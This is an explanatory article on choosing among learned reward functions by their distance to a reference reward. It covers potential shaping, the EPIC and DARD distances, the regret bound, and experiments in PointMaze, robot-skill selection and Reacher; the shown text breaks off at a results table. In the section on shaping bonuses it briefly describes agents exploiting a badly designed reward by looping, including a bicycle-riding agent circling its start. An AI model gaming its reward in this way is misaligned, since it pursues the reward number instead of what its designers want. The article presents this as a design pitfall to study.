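# Choosing among learned reward functions by their distance to a reference reward

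## Reward functions, candidates and the selection rule

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains the agent to make the total of these numbers as large as possible, so the reward function determines what behaviour the training produces. In chess, the reward function is short and gives one point for a win. For a kitchen robot, it is long and hard to write, so engineers often fit it to human data instead. They may well end up with several fitted reward functions and must then choose one to train the robot on.

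One procedure measures the distance from each learned reward function to a reference reward and selects the closest. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed such a distance in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and believed it was the first method for quantitatively evaluating a reward function without training an agent on it.

### States, returns and policies

A state is the situation at one moment. For a robot that carries mugs from a living-room table to a dish rack in the kitchen, the state consists of where the robot is, what its gripper holds and where the mugs are. An action is something the robot can do in that state, such as rolling forward or closing the gripper. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, closing the gripper on a wet handle might secure the mug with probability 0.9 and drop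 it with probability 0.1. One step consists of a state s, an action a and a next state s′, and the reward function R assigns it the number R(s, a, s′).

A whole run of steps is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot gets a reward of 10 for the step that puts the mug in the rack and nothing for any other step. A robot that puts the mug in the rack on its fourth step has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that first goes round the sofa and does so on its sixth step has a return of 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90.

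A policy gives the probability that the robot takes each action in each state. Because the dynamics involve chance, the relevant measure of a policy is its expected return, the average return over the trajectories it could produce. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Regret is the true reward lost by following one policy instead of a better one. In the example, the detour round the sofa has a regret of about 1.39.

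### Why there are several candidates

Engineers can learn a reward from demonstrations through inverse reinforcement learning. A person steers a robot through the task, and an algorithm searches for a reward under which that behaviour would be optimal. As Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Some algorithms therefore favour rewards whose optimal policies keep as much randomness as possible, while others return a probability distribution over rewards.

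Comparisons are another source. A person watches two short clips of robot behaviour and picks the better one. The usual method assumes that the probability of picking clip 1 depends on S₁ and S₂, the sums of reward within each clip:

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(S₂ − S₁))

Training then adjusts the learned reward to make the choices people made as probable as possible. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) objected to the assumption that people look only at the reward collected during a clip. In their example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward and the approach does not, so the formula gives a higher probability to people choosing the car that is about to crash. Knox and colleagues replaced the sums of reward with a measure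 of how far each clip's actions fall short of optimal ones. On preferences they gathered from people in a grid-world task, their version predicted the choices better and led to better policies. The same preference data can therefore produce different learned rewards, depending on the assumed model of how people choose.

People can also supply numerical scores. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models, which take in images or video together with text, to score a video of a robot episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Current systems mix the sources. *Robometer* (2026), for example, trains one robot reward model on progress labels and on comparisons of whole trajectories. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also lists reward programs written by language models.

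The training data matter a good deal even when the method is fixed. Lee and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on different data mixtures. With the full mixture, its scores differed from the human-checked labels by 0.845 points on average. The error rose to 1.075 when they left out successful videos cut short to look like partial failures, and to 1.450 when they left out all artificial failures.

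Learned reward functions can also differ by chance, because training starts from random numbers. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used different random starts and random resampling of the data to produce a deliberately varied set of reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models for text and found that they were nearly equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reported substantial variance in the scores that ten models trained on the same data gave to the same answers, and constant offsets could not explain it. These experiments concern language models. Robot reward networks also start from random numbers, so they probably show a similar effect, though its size could differ.

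### Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces

The obvious way to choose among learned rewards is to train a policy on each one and examine what the policy does. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method. When a benchmark supplies the true reward, researchers can also compute the policy's return under it.

Training and testing a policy for each candidate reward takes a lot of time, especially on hardware. For each of three sources of reward, Lee and colleagues trained a physical arm for 6,000 steps per task and then ran 20 test trials. Their benchmark covers 22 models, so training on all of them in the same way would take 132,000 steps per task. The process can also be unsafe because it requires running an untested policy. Wulfe and colleagues give autonomous driving and healthcare as fields where this is often ruled out.

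A bad rollout may also result from a failure in training. If the reward matches what the user wants but the optimiser fails to find a good policy for it, the result is a false negative. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that an observer often cannot tell whether the reward or the optimiser failed. A control run in which a person gives the reward can help. With one off-the-shelf model as the reward, Lee and colleagues' robot arm went from 5% to only 10% success at moving a toy onto a towel, but the same training algorithm reached 75% with a person giving the reward. The algorithm could learn the task, so the model's scores were probably the problem. This control required a person to label every training episode.

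False positives are harder to deal with, because a mistaken reward can still produce correct behavior. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learner that ranks them A, C, B. For the mug robot, let A be the mug in the rack, B the mug on the counter and C the mug on the floor. As long as the rack is available, the robot puts the mug there under either reward, so watching it would not reveal the error. If the rack is full, the robot with the mistaken reward puts the mug on the floor instead of the counter.

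A change in dynamics can expose an error in the same way. Gleave and colleagues built two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a grid of nine squares. If every move succeeds, both have the same optimal policy, which runs along the middle row. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes the top row and incurs a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a penalty of 4 for falling. A rollout on the non-slippery grid would suggest that the two rewards are interchangeable.

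### The selection rule and its three objects

Selection by distance skips the policy training. Given candidates R₁ to Rₙ, a reference R_ref and a distance d, the rule is:

chosen index = arg minᵢ d(Rᵢ, R_ref)

In words: compute the distance from each candidate to the reference and keep the candidate for which it is smallest.

RoboReward applies a simple version of this rule. The candidates are 22 vision-language models, the reference is a set of human-verified labels on 2,831 episodes, and the distance is the mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's score and the label. Lee and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model had the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The highest error was 1.607. The team had already used the rule during training, when they kept the saved version of each model with the lowest error on a separate validation set. The validation labels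 mixed human scores with scores from an automated pipeline, and only the final test set had every example checked by humans, so the two references differed in quality.

The reference reward can differ from the true reward, which would express exactly what the designers want. The two can coincide in a benchmark, where researchers write down a reward, hide it from the learner and use it for evaluation. Gleave and colleagues say that learned rewards can rarely be compared with the true reward outside such benchmarks. They suggest that benchmark builders train a proxy on a large body of human data and use it in place of the true reward when they evaluate rewards learned from less data. The reference is then itself a learned reward, produced by a process much like the one that produced the candidates.

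Human labels are also a stand-in for the true reward. Under the RoboReward rubric, scorers rate the final state of an episode. If the mug robot knocks over a lamp on its way to the kitchen and then sets the mug neatly in the rack, a scorer who follows such a rubric literally could give it a 5. That score is the reference, and the model that predicts it is the candidate, but the true reward would also take the lamp into account.

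### Changes to a reward that make no difference

A usable distance has to ignore some differences between rewards, such as scale. Multiplying a reward by any positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant, so the order of policies doesn't change. Ordinary numerical distance doesn't account for this. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) observe in *STARC* that a reward and a scaled-up copy of it can be arbitrarily far apart even though they rank all policies identically. Conversely, a reward shrunk almost to zero is very close to its own negative, but the two rank policies in opposite orders.

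Potential shaping is a less obvious change of this sort. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add the discounted difference in potential to each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step leaves the optimal policies unchanged. This is because most of the added terms cancel when summed along a trajectory. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), so the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and so is unaffected by the policy.

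If the kitchen has a potential of 5 and every other room has 0, with γ at 0.9 as before, entering the kitchen earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each later step inside it earns 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. If the robot enters on its third step and stays forever, the bonus and the total of the later losses are each worth 3.645 after discounting. The extra reward therefore sums to zero over the whole run, though it can still guide the robot early in training.

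Bonuses without this structure can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a small undiscounted problem in which each move has a reward of −1 and a designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so an agent can gain 1 per round by moving back and forth forever. If the bonus comes from a potential, the step back also loses the 3, and the round totals −2, as it did originally. Klassen quotes a 1998 report of the same failure, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for driving towards its goal but not penalised for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

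With discounting, an agent may still collect some shaping reward by going around a loop, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions. But the total shaping reward over the whole run is the same for every policy, so looping gains nothing. Since every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, including the order of suboptimal policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states explicitly.

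Gleave and colleagues combine scaling and shaping in one definition. Two bounded rewards are equivalent if, for some positive λ and some bounded potential Φ,

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for all starting states and all dynamics. Adding a constant c to every reward also gives an equivalent reward, since it corresponds to a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state. Ng and colleagues showed that any added term that does not come from a potential will, for some reward and some dynamics, make a worse policy look optimal. If the dynamics are known and fixed, it is also harmless to move reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping its average the same.

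So d should be zero between equivalent rewards, even when their values differ everywhere. A distance that allows this is called a pseudometric. It is still symmetric and still obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, is zero between equivalent rewards, but mean absolute error may not be. A model that scored every episode exactly one point too low would put all the episodes in the right order and still have an error of 1, which is worse than the error of many models in the RoboReward ranking.

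Even if d ignores every harmless change to a reward, it may weigh the harmful ones badly, for instance by averaging over steps that the trained robot will hardly ever take. Skalse and colleagues raise the related objection that optimising a reward shifts the agent's behaviour away from the test set used to check that reward.

The selection rule also depends on whether R_ref is right, which improving d cannot establish. If R_ref wrongly ranks the rack first, the floor second and the counter last, the nearest candidate will make the same mistake, and the rule will select it over a candidate with the user's true order.

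## The case for choosing the nearest candidate: the EPIC distance

Suppose for now that the reference reward is right. Gleave and colleagues argue that comparing a learned reward with it directly avoids both weaknesses of the rollout method. The comparison needs no training run, so a failed run can't make a good reward look bad. It can also find errors in situations the robot hasn't encountered. If a mug robot's reward ranks the floor above the counter, the comparison can detect this before the rack is ever full.

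The comparison is also fast. Gleave and colleagues timed 25 comparisons among five reward functions in PointMass, a simulated task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach the middle. Computing a quick version of their distance took 17 seconds. They estimated that training policies on the five rewards, with three random starts each, would have taken over four hours.

Such savings matter more now that language models write rewards in batches. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of Eureka, a system that works this way, on a task where a robot arm presses a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, and Eureka trained a policy on each for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, suggest using distances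 to screen rewards before training starts.

### Why ordinary distance picks the wrong candidate

Let the rack, the counter and the floor have true values of 2, 1 and 0. One learned reward gives them 20, 10 and 0. This is the true reward times ten, so it leads to the same behaviour. Another learned reward gives them 2, 0 and 1, which makes the floor better than the counter.

Ordinary distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each value. This gives √(18² + 9² + 0²), or about 20.1, for the harmless candidate and √(0² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.4, for the one with the wrong order. The selection rule would therefore choose the candidate with the wrong order, which sends mugs to the floor.

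Gleave and colleagues used the Pearson distance instead, which depends only on the correlation ρ between two rewards:

D_ρ = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

To find the correlation, we first subtract each reward's average from its values, which leaves (1, 0, −1) for the true reward, (10, 0, −10) for the first candidate and (1, −1, 0) for the second. We then multiply the true reward's entries by the candidate's matching entries, add the products, and divide by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first candidate has a correlation of 20 / (√2 × √200) = 1 with the true reward, and the second has 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5.

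| Reward | Rack | Counter | Floor | Ordinary distance | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten times larger | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Wrong order | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The Pearson distance reverses the choice. It always lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change it. Exactly opposite rewards are at distance 1, and uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart.

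### Removing potential shaping

Correlation does not correct for potential shaping. Suppose the house has only two places, the kitchen and everywhere else, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the kitchen. If we add shaping with a potential of 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, with γ at 0.9, the best policies stay the same. But the correlation between the original and shaped rewards over the four possible moves is only 0.74, and their Pearson distance is 0.36.

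EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) therefore rewrites both rewards in a canonical form before it correlates them:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is the average over S, S′ and A, where S and S′ are drawn independently from one distribution over states and A is drawn from a distribution over actions. The formula corrects the reward for a step using the average reward for leaving s′, the average reward for leaving s and the average reward overall.

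Each correction cancels a particular part of the shaping. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from both the reward for the step and the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts that average, so Φ(s) cancels. Shaping also adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for the step and subtracts Φ(s′) from the average reward for leaving s′. The formula adds γ times that average, so γΦ(s′) cancels too. The last term removes any constant added to the whole reward. The only potential terms left are γ times the average of Φ over S minus γ times its average over S′, and these cancel because S and S′ are drawn from the same distribution.

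In the two-place house, with all moves equally weighted, the numbers are as follows.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere to elsewhere | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Elsewhere to kitchen | 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen to elsewhere | 0 | −5 | −0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the move into the kitchen has a reward of 5.5. Moves that start in the kitchen average −2.25, moves that start elsewhere average 2.75, and all moves average 0.25. The canonical value of the move is 5.5 + 0.9 × (−2.25) − 2.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.5. Under the original reward, all three averages are 0.5, and the canonical value is again 0.5.

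The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the canonical forms:

D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = D_ρ(C(R_A), C(R_B))

The EPIC distance is zero for equivalent rewards and at most 1 otherwise. For the rack, counter and floor, it still gives 0 and 0.5 if the three are equally common destinations, because putting a reward that depends only on where a step ends into canonical form only subtracts a constant. For Path and Cliff, the two grid rewards that lead to the same behaviour as long as the agent never slips, the distance is 0.27.

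These formulas don't use the dynamics of the environment. Gleave and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since the robot may later work somewhere with different dynamics. But the averages therefore include impossible jumps between states, and Wulfe and colleagues object that a learned reward can be badly wrong on those jumps.

### Which steps the comparison covers

EPIC computes the correlation over steps (s, a, s′) from a coverage distribution, which assigns a probability to every step. For large problems, Gleave and colleagues estimated the distance by sampling 32,768 steps for the correlation and 32,768 state-action pairs for the averages, which required about a billion queries to the reward function. The quick version in the timing test used 4,096 of each.

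The choice of coverage distribution can determine which candidate is nearest. Suppose the distribution includes steps that end at the rack and at the counter but none that end on the floor. The true reward then gives the values 2 and 1, and the candidate with the wrong order gives 2 and 0. Because each reward has only two values and both decrease from the rack to the counter, their correlation is 1, and the distance to the bad candidate is zero.

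Gleave and colleagues recommend distributions that broadly cover the plausible steps. Broad distributions also limit the effect of an error in the reward for a single step. With nine states and five actions, all equally likely, and γ at 0.95, an error of 1 shifts the correction terms of the canonical form by at most about 0.025.

Broad coverage of transitions can be hard to get. Nyanhongo and colleagues give the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time in four directions meets fewer than 400 transitions. They argue that the missing transitions distort the averages in the canonical form, and they propose a modified distance that adds averaging terms to compensate.

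### The regret bound

The main theoretical argument for EPIC is a theorem that turns a distance into a limit on regret. Let R_A be the reference and R_B a candidate, both on finite sets of states and actions, and let the robot follow a policy that is optimal for the candidate. Its regret under the reference is then at most

(16 K ‖R_A‖₂ / (1 − γ)) × D_EPIC(R_A, R_B)

The term ‖R_A‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the reference reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the robot will do. K must be large enough that no step, at any time, is more than K times as probable under either reward's optimal policy as under the coverage distribution.

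The proof shows where the factors come from. It starts with the average gap between the two rewards over the coverage distribution. A policy may encounter these gaps up to K times as often as the coverage distribution does, which gives the factor K, and summing them over time with discounting gives 1/(1 − γ). The two rewards can disagree about the return of either policy, which gives a factor of 2. Converting the EPIC distance into an average gap between canonical rewards of unit size gives another factor of 2. Returning to the original size of the reference multiplies the bound by at most 4, because the canonical form is a sum of four terms, none larger than the reference. The constants 2, 2 and 4 multiply to give the 16 in the bound.

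With uniform coverage, every step has the same probability, so K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, whatever the dynamics. The theorem therefore applies to every environment with the same states and actions, whereas a rollout measures regret only in the environment where it takes place.

The theorem also gives a reason to choose the nearest candidate. Under uniform coverage, the multiplier is the same for all candidates because it depends only on the reference, γ and the number of possible steps. The nearest candidate therefore has the lowest upper bound on regret. A candidate's regret goes to zero as its distance to the reference goes to zero.

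But the ceiling is very high. Take a grid with nine states and five actions, a γ of 0.95 and uniform coverage. K can be as large as 9² × 5 = 405, and the multiplier on the distance is then 16 × 405 / 0.05 = 129,600 times the size of the reward. Suppose every step earns either 1 or −1, so that the size of the reward is 1. Every return is then between −20 and 20, so no policy can have a regret of more than 40. The theorem improves on this limit only if the EPIC distance is below about 0.0003, which means a correlation above 0.9999998. None of the learned rewards in the experiments below come close to that.

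If every move on the grid succeeds, only 45 steps are possible. Leaving out the impossible steps and covering those 45 uniformly reduces the multiplier to 14,400, but the guarantee then no longer extends to a slippery version of the grid.

The theorem also gives no matching lower limit on regret, so a candidate with a higher ceiling may turn out to have less regret than one with a lower ceiling. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between rewards can give a lower limit that holds in all environments. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy has the same expected return, so regret is zero however different the rewards are.

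A similar bound holds for continuous states and actions if rewards change smoothly. It has an extra term for the mismatch between the coverage distribution and the steps the policies take. So the theory supports choosing the nearest candidate when distances are very small, but for typical distances the evidence has to come from experiments.

### Two simpler distances

Gleave and colleagues found no established methods to compare EPIC with, so they made two. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) computes the return of each whole trajectory in a set under both rewards, then applies the Pearson distance to the two lists of returns. It is easy to implement and builds on researchers' existing practice of plotting such returns against each other. However, shaping can distort ERC because it subtracts the potential of the starting state from each return. This is harmless if every trajectory starts in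 the same state, but if the starting state varies, the subtractions can outweigh the real differences between trajectories.

Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC) is an attempt to fix ordinary distance. It searches all rescaled and shaped versions of one reward for the version closest to the other reward, then divides that distance by the corresponding distance from a reward that is zero everywhere. In large problems the search relies on gradient descent, which may not find the closest version. The result can also depend on which reward comes first.

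Both weaknesses appeared in PointMass, which has random starting states. The test compared a sparse reward, which is 1 within 0.05 of the middle, with a shaped version of it. The correct distance between them is zero. EPIC gave less than 0.001, ERC gave 0.56 and NPEC gave 0.58. The full set of NPEC results for this task took 31 hours to compute.

EPIC did not perform best in every comparison. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the researchers compared rewards for running and backflipping, each either forwards or backwards. The EPIC distance between any running reward and any backflipping reward was about 0.71, which is the distance between uncorrelated rewards. ERC gave lower distances when the directions matched, which seems sensible.

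### The PointMaze experiment

The main test of whether distance predicts behaviour used PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to a goal. The researchers learned four rewards in a training maze, all from data generated with the true reward:

- a regression reward, fitted directly to the true reward's numbers
- a preference reward, fitted to comparisons between short trajectories
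- two adversarial rewards, which came from demonstrations by an expert policy. This method trains a reward to tell the expert's steps from a learner's, while it trains the learner to imitate the expert. One of the two rewards took only the state as input, and the other took the state and the action.

They then measured each reward's distance from the true one. To see what behaviour each reward produced, they trained new policies on it from nine random starts and scored them with the true reward. They did this in the training maze and in a test maze with the wall in a different position, where a policy from the training maze would run into it. The distances below use coverage from a policy that acts at random in the training maze. Returns closer to zero are better.

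| Reward | EPIC | NPEC | ERC | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference | 0.069 | 0.009 | 0.025 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, state only | 0.572 | 0.817 | 0.549 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, state and action | 0.776 | 1.067 | 0.803 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

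The distances separate the good rewards from the bad ones. An EPIC distance of 0.036 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.997 with the true reward, and 0.069 to about 0.991. The state-only adversarial reward has a correlation of about 0.35. The other adversarial reward is further from the true reward than an uncorrelated reward would be. Policies trained on the two near rewards did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, while those trained on the two distant rewards failed in both mazes.

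The adversarial rewards also show that judging a reward by its learner's behaviour can mislead. The learners trained alongside these two rewards reached returns of −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, about as good as any in the table, but new policies trained on the finished rewards reached −27.3 and −30.7. Someone who looked only at the original learners would have approved both rewards.

All three distances put the four rewards in the same order here, but they differed in how much the order and the values depended on coverage. Gleave and colleagues repeated the measurements with steps from an expert policy and from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Each reward's EPIC distance changed by less than a factor of two, and the EPIC order stayed the same. With random coverage, the state-only adversarial reward was 96 times as far from the reference as the preference reward under NPEC,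 but with expert coverage it was only twice as far. ERC's ratio for the same pair fell from 22 to about 1.5.

EPIC could still give misleading distances when coverage was extreme. When the researchers confined the steps to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the preference reward was nearest, at 0.463, and the regression reward's distance changed to 0.705. A reward called Mirage, which they designed to exploit gaps in coverage, succeeded with both random and expert steps.

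The experiment is much less informative about choosing between two good candidates. In the training maze, the regression and preference rewards had returns too close to separate, with overlapping 95% intervals. In the test maze, the preference reward did better, with an interval of −5.22 to −4.88 against −6.83 to −5.63 for the regression reward. The regression reward was nearer to the true reward under all three distances, so the selection rule would have picked the worse one for the test maze.

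The policies trained on the true reward reached only −6.59 in the test maze, worse than those trained on the preference reward. No policy can score higher under the true reward than an optimal one, so training on the true reward must have fallen short of the optimum. The preference reward was probably easier to learn from in that maze. By design, EPIC does not measure how easy a reward is to learn from, so it cannot predict this kind of advantage.

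The result comes from four learned rewards in one simulated task, so it supports using EPIC to discard bad candidates more than to rank good ones. Gleave and colleagues encouraged researchers to report EPIC alongside tests of trained policies.

### Choosing robot skills by EPIC distance

Measuring distances to the right reward can be useful even to a designer who has that reward and could train on it. One use is benchmarking. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for evaluation on existing data that include the true rewards. The candidates may also come with trained policies, in which case choosing a reward also provides a working policy.

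*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (Adeniji, Xie and Abbeel, 2022) uses EPIC in this second way. A robot first practises without a task and learns a range of skills, such as pushing a block in different directions. A list of numbers, z, identifies each skill. During practice, a network learns to score how well a step fits a given skill, and this score is the reward used to train the skill. Each skill therefore has a learned reward and a policy that does well on it.

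When a task arrives with its own reward, the method computes

z* = arg min_z D_EPIC(R_skill(z), R_task)

and runs the policy for z*. The skill rewards are the candidates and the task reward is the reference, so this is the selection rule exactly. The robot doesn't have to try anything out. The coverage consists of states sampled at random within the rough limits of the workspace. After the choice, the robot can continue training on the task reward.

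Adeniji and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Franka. The skills varied continuously, so the team tried several methods of searching for the nearest one. The table shows the reward that the selected skill earned before any further training, averaged over three random starts. The EPIC column gives results for a search that repeatedly samples skills and concentrates on the nearest ones found so far. The next column gives results for running ten random skills on the robot and keeping the best.

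| Task | Nearest by EPIC | Best of ten tried | One random skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch: reach a target | 95.9 | 85.0 | 16.7 |
| Fetch: push a block | 80.2 | 74.3 | 51.5 |
| Kitchen: move a kettle | 105 | 105 | 18.7 |
| Kitchen: slide a cabinet open | 5.00 | 4.81 | 2.00 |
| Kitchen: open a hinged cabinet | 175 | 175 | 7.02 |
| Kitchen: flip a light switch | 182 | 190 | 53.7 |

On five of the six tasks, the nearest skill was about as good as the best of ten tried skills, or better, and choosing it took no time on the robot. Part of its advantage comes from the size of the search, because computing a distance takes so little compute that the method could examine thousands of skills. It also did well with a smaller search, where the nearest of 100 random skills scored 92.5 on reaching and 77.6 on pushing. Trying skills out could still give better results if the robot had enough time. A much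 longer search of that kind scored 208 on the light switch, and a coarse grid of ten skills scored 97.3 on reaching.

In the same study, Adeniji and colleagues tested whether the choice of distance mattered. The skill selected with EPIC scored 21.0, compared with 8.71 for the sum of absolute differences and 7.87 for squared differences. When they added a learned scale factor to the two ordinary distances, the scores fell to 5.51 and 3.95. Correcting the scale was therefore not enough to make ordinary distances work, which fits the case for removing shaping as well.

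Results on longer tasks were mixed. The researchers divided each task into stages with separate rewards, chose a skill for each stage by EPIC distance, and compared this with choosing skills by trying them on the robot. When the arm had to push a block around a barrier, the best EPIC search scored 57.5 on the easy version and 88.2 on the hard one, while robot trials scored 65.5 and 65.4. With a tunnel in place of the barrier, the best EPIC search scored 49.1 and 58.4, while robot trials scored 52.2 and 14.5. The ranking of the search methods also changed from task to task, and the one that did best on the barrier scored only 35.7 on the hard tunnel. The EPIC method still had to run the robot some of the time on these longer tasks, because it used the steps from one skill as coverage for choosing the next.

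The method depends on a task reward that varies across the workspace. In a flat test world one unit wide, Adeniji and colleagues replaced a smooth reward with one that gave reward only within 0.03 of the goal, and the distances became largely uninformative. A circle of that radius covers about 0.3% of the area, so very few of the sampled states received any reward. Widening the radius to 0.07, or about 1.5% of the area, restored a usable pattern in the distances. Robot tasks often have a reward like the narrower one, with a single point for success and nothing otherwise.

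## The case for a distance that uses the environment's dynamics: DARD and STARC

Wulfe and colleagues consider EPIC unreliable for learned rewards because it averages over impossible transitions. In their example, a home robot teleports across a room. The training data contain no such transition, so the learned reward for it is likely to be arbitrary, yet EPIC uses that reward to compute the distance.

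A single wrong value on an impossible move can make the EPIC distance large. Suppose a flat has five rooms in a row, with the kitchen at the far end, and the robot can stay where it is or move to an adjacent room, which gives 13 possible moves. The true reward is 1 for every move that ends in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. A candidate matches it on all 13 possible moves but gives 10 instead of 1 to the impossible jump from the first room straight to the kitchen. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour, yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.51, with γ at 0.9, all rooms weighted equally in the averages and the correlation taken over the 13 possible moves. The wrong value raises the average reward for leaving the first room from 0.2 to 2, and the canonical form carries this error into every move that starts or ends there. The selection rule would then prefer any candidate with a distance below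 0.51, even one with wrong values on possible moves.

Defenders of EPIC can reply that the dynamics may change. If a builder puts a door between the first room and the kitchen, the jump becomes an ordinary move. A robot trained on the candidate would then go back and forth through the door, collecting 10 on every second step, instead of staying in the kitchen as it should. The distance of 0.51 is a fair warning of this. Wulfe and colleagues agree that, without knowledge of the dynamics, one could justifiably call two such rewards different. Their argument applies to physical settings where the dynamics will stay much the same between training and use.

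### DARD: averaging over nearby steps

Wulfe and colleagues' alternative is DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance). It requires a transition model T, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Engineers can take T from a simulator or learn it from data. DARD transforms each reward as follows:

C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here A is a random action, S′ is a next state that the model predicts from s, and S″ is a next state that it predicts from s′. The DARD distance is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards.

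Potential shaping still cancels. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, which the second and third terms remove by contributing −γΦ(s′) and Φ(s). Those two terms also add γ²Φ(S″) and −γΦ(S′), which the fourth term cancels. This holds even when the transition model is inaccurate, so a bad model can't make two equivalent rewards look different.

The last term is a compromise, because the steps it evaluates can be impossible but are always short. It uses the reward for a step from S′ to S″, where S″ is a state the robot can reach from s′ but perhaps not from S′. In the flat, S′ and S″ are never more than three rooms apart. The jump from the first room to the kitchen spans a distance of four, so the calculation never includes it, and the DARD distance between the two rewards is zero.

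### DARD's results

In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent moves to a series of goals while it avoids other moving balls. In Reacher, a robot arm has to bring its tip to a target. The team compared five rewards with the true one:

- the true reward with potential shaping
- the shaped reward with random noise on impossible steps
- a regression reward, fitted to the shaped reward on ordinary data
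- a regression reward fitted to randomly paired states, so that its training data included the jumps that EPIC uses
- a preference reward, fitted to comparisons as before.

They then trained policies on each reward and measured each policy's return under the true reward. The distances in the table use coverage from a policy that acts at random. All figures are averages over five complete runs.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
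|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, noise on impossible steps | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, random pairs | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preference | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

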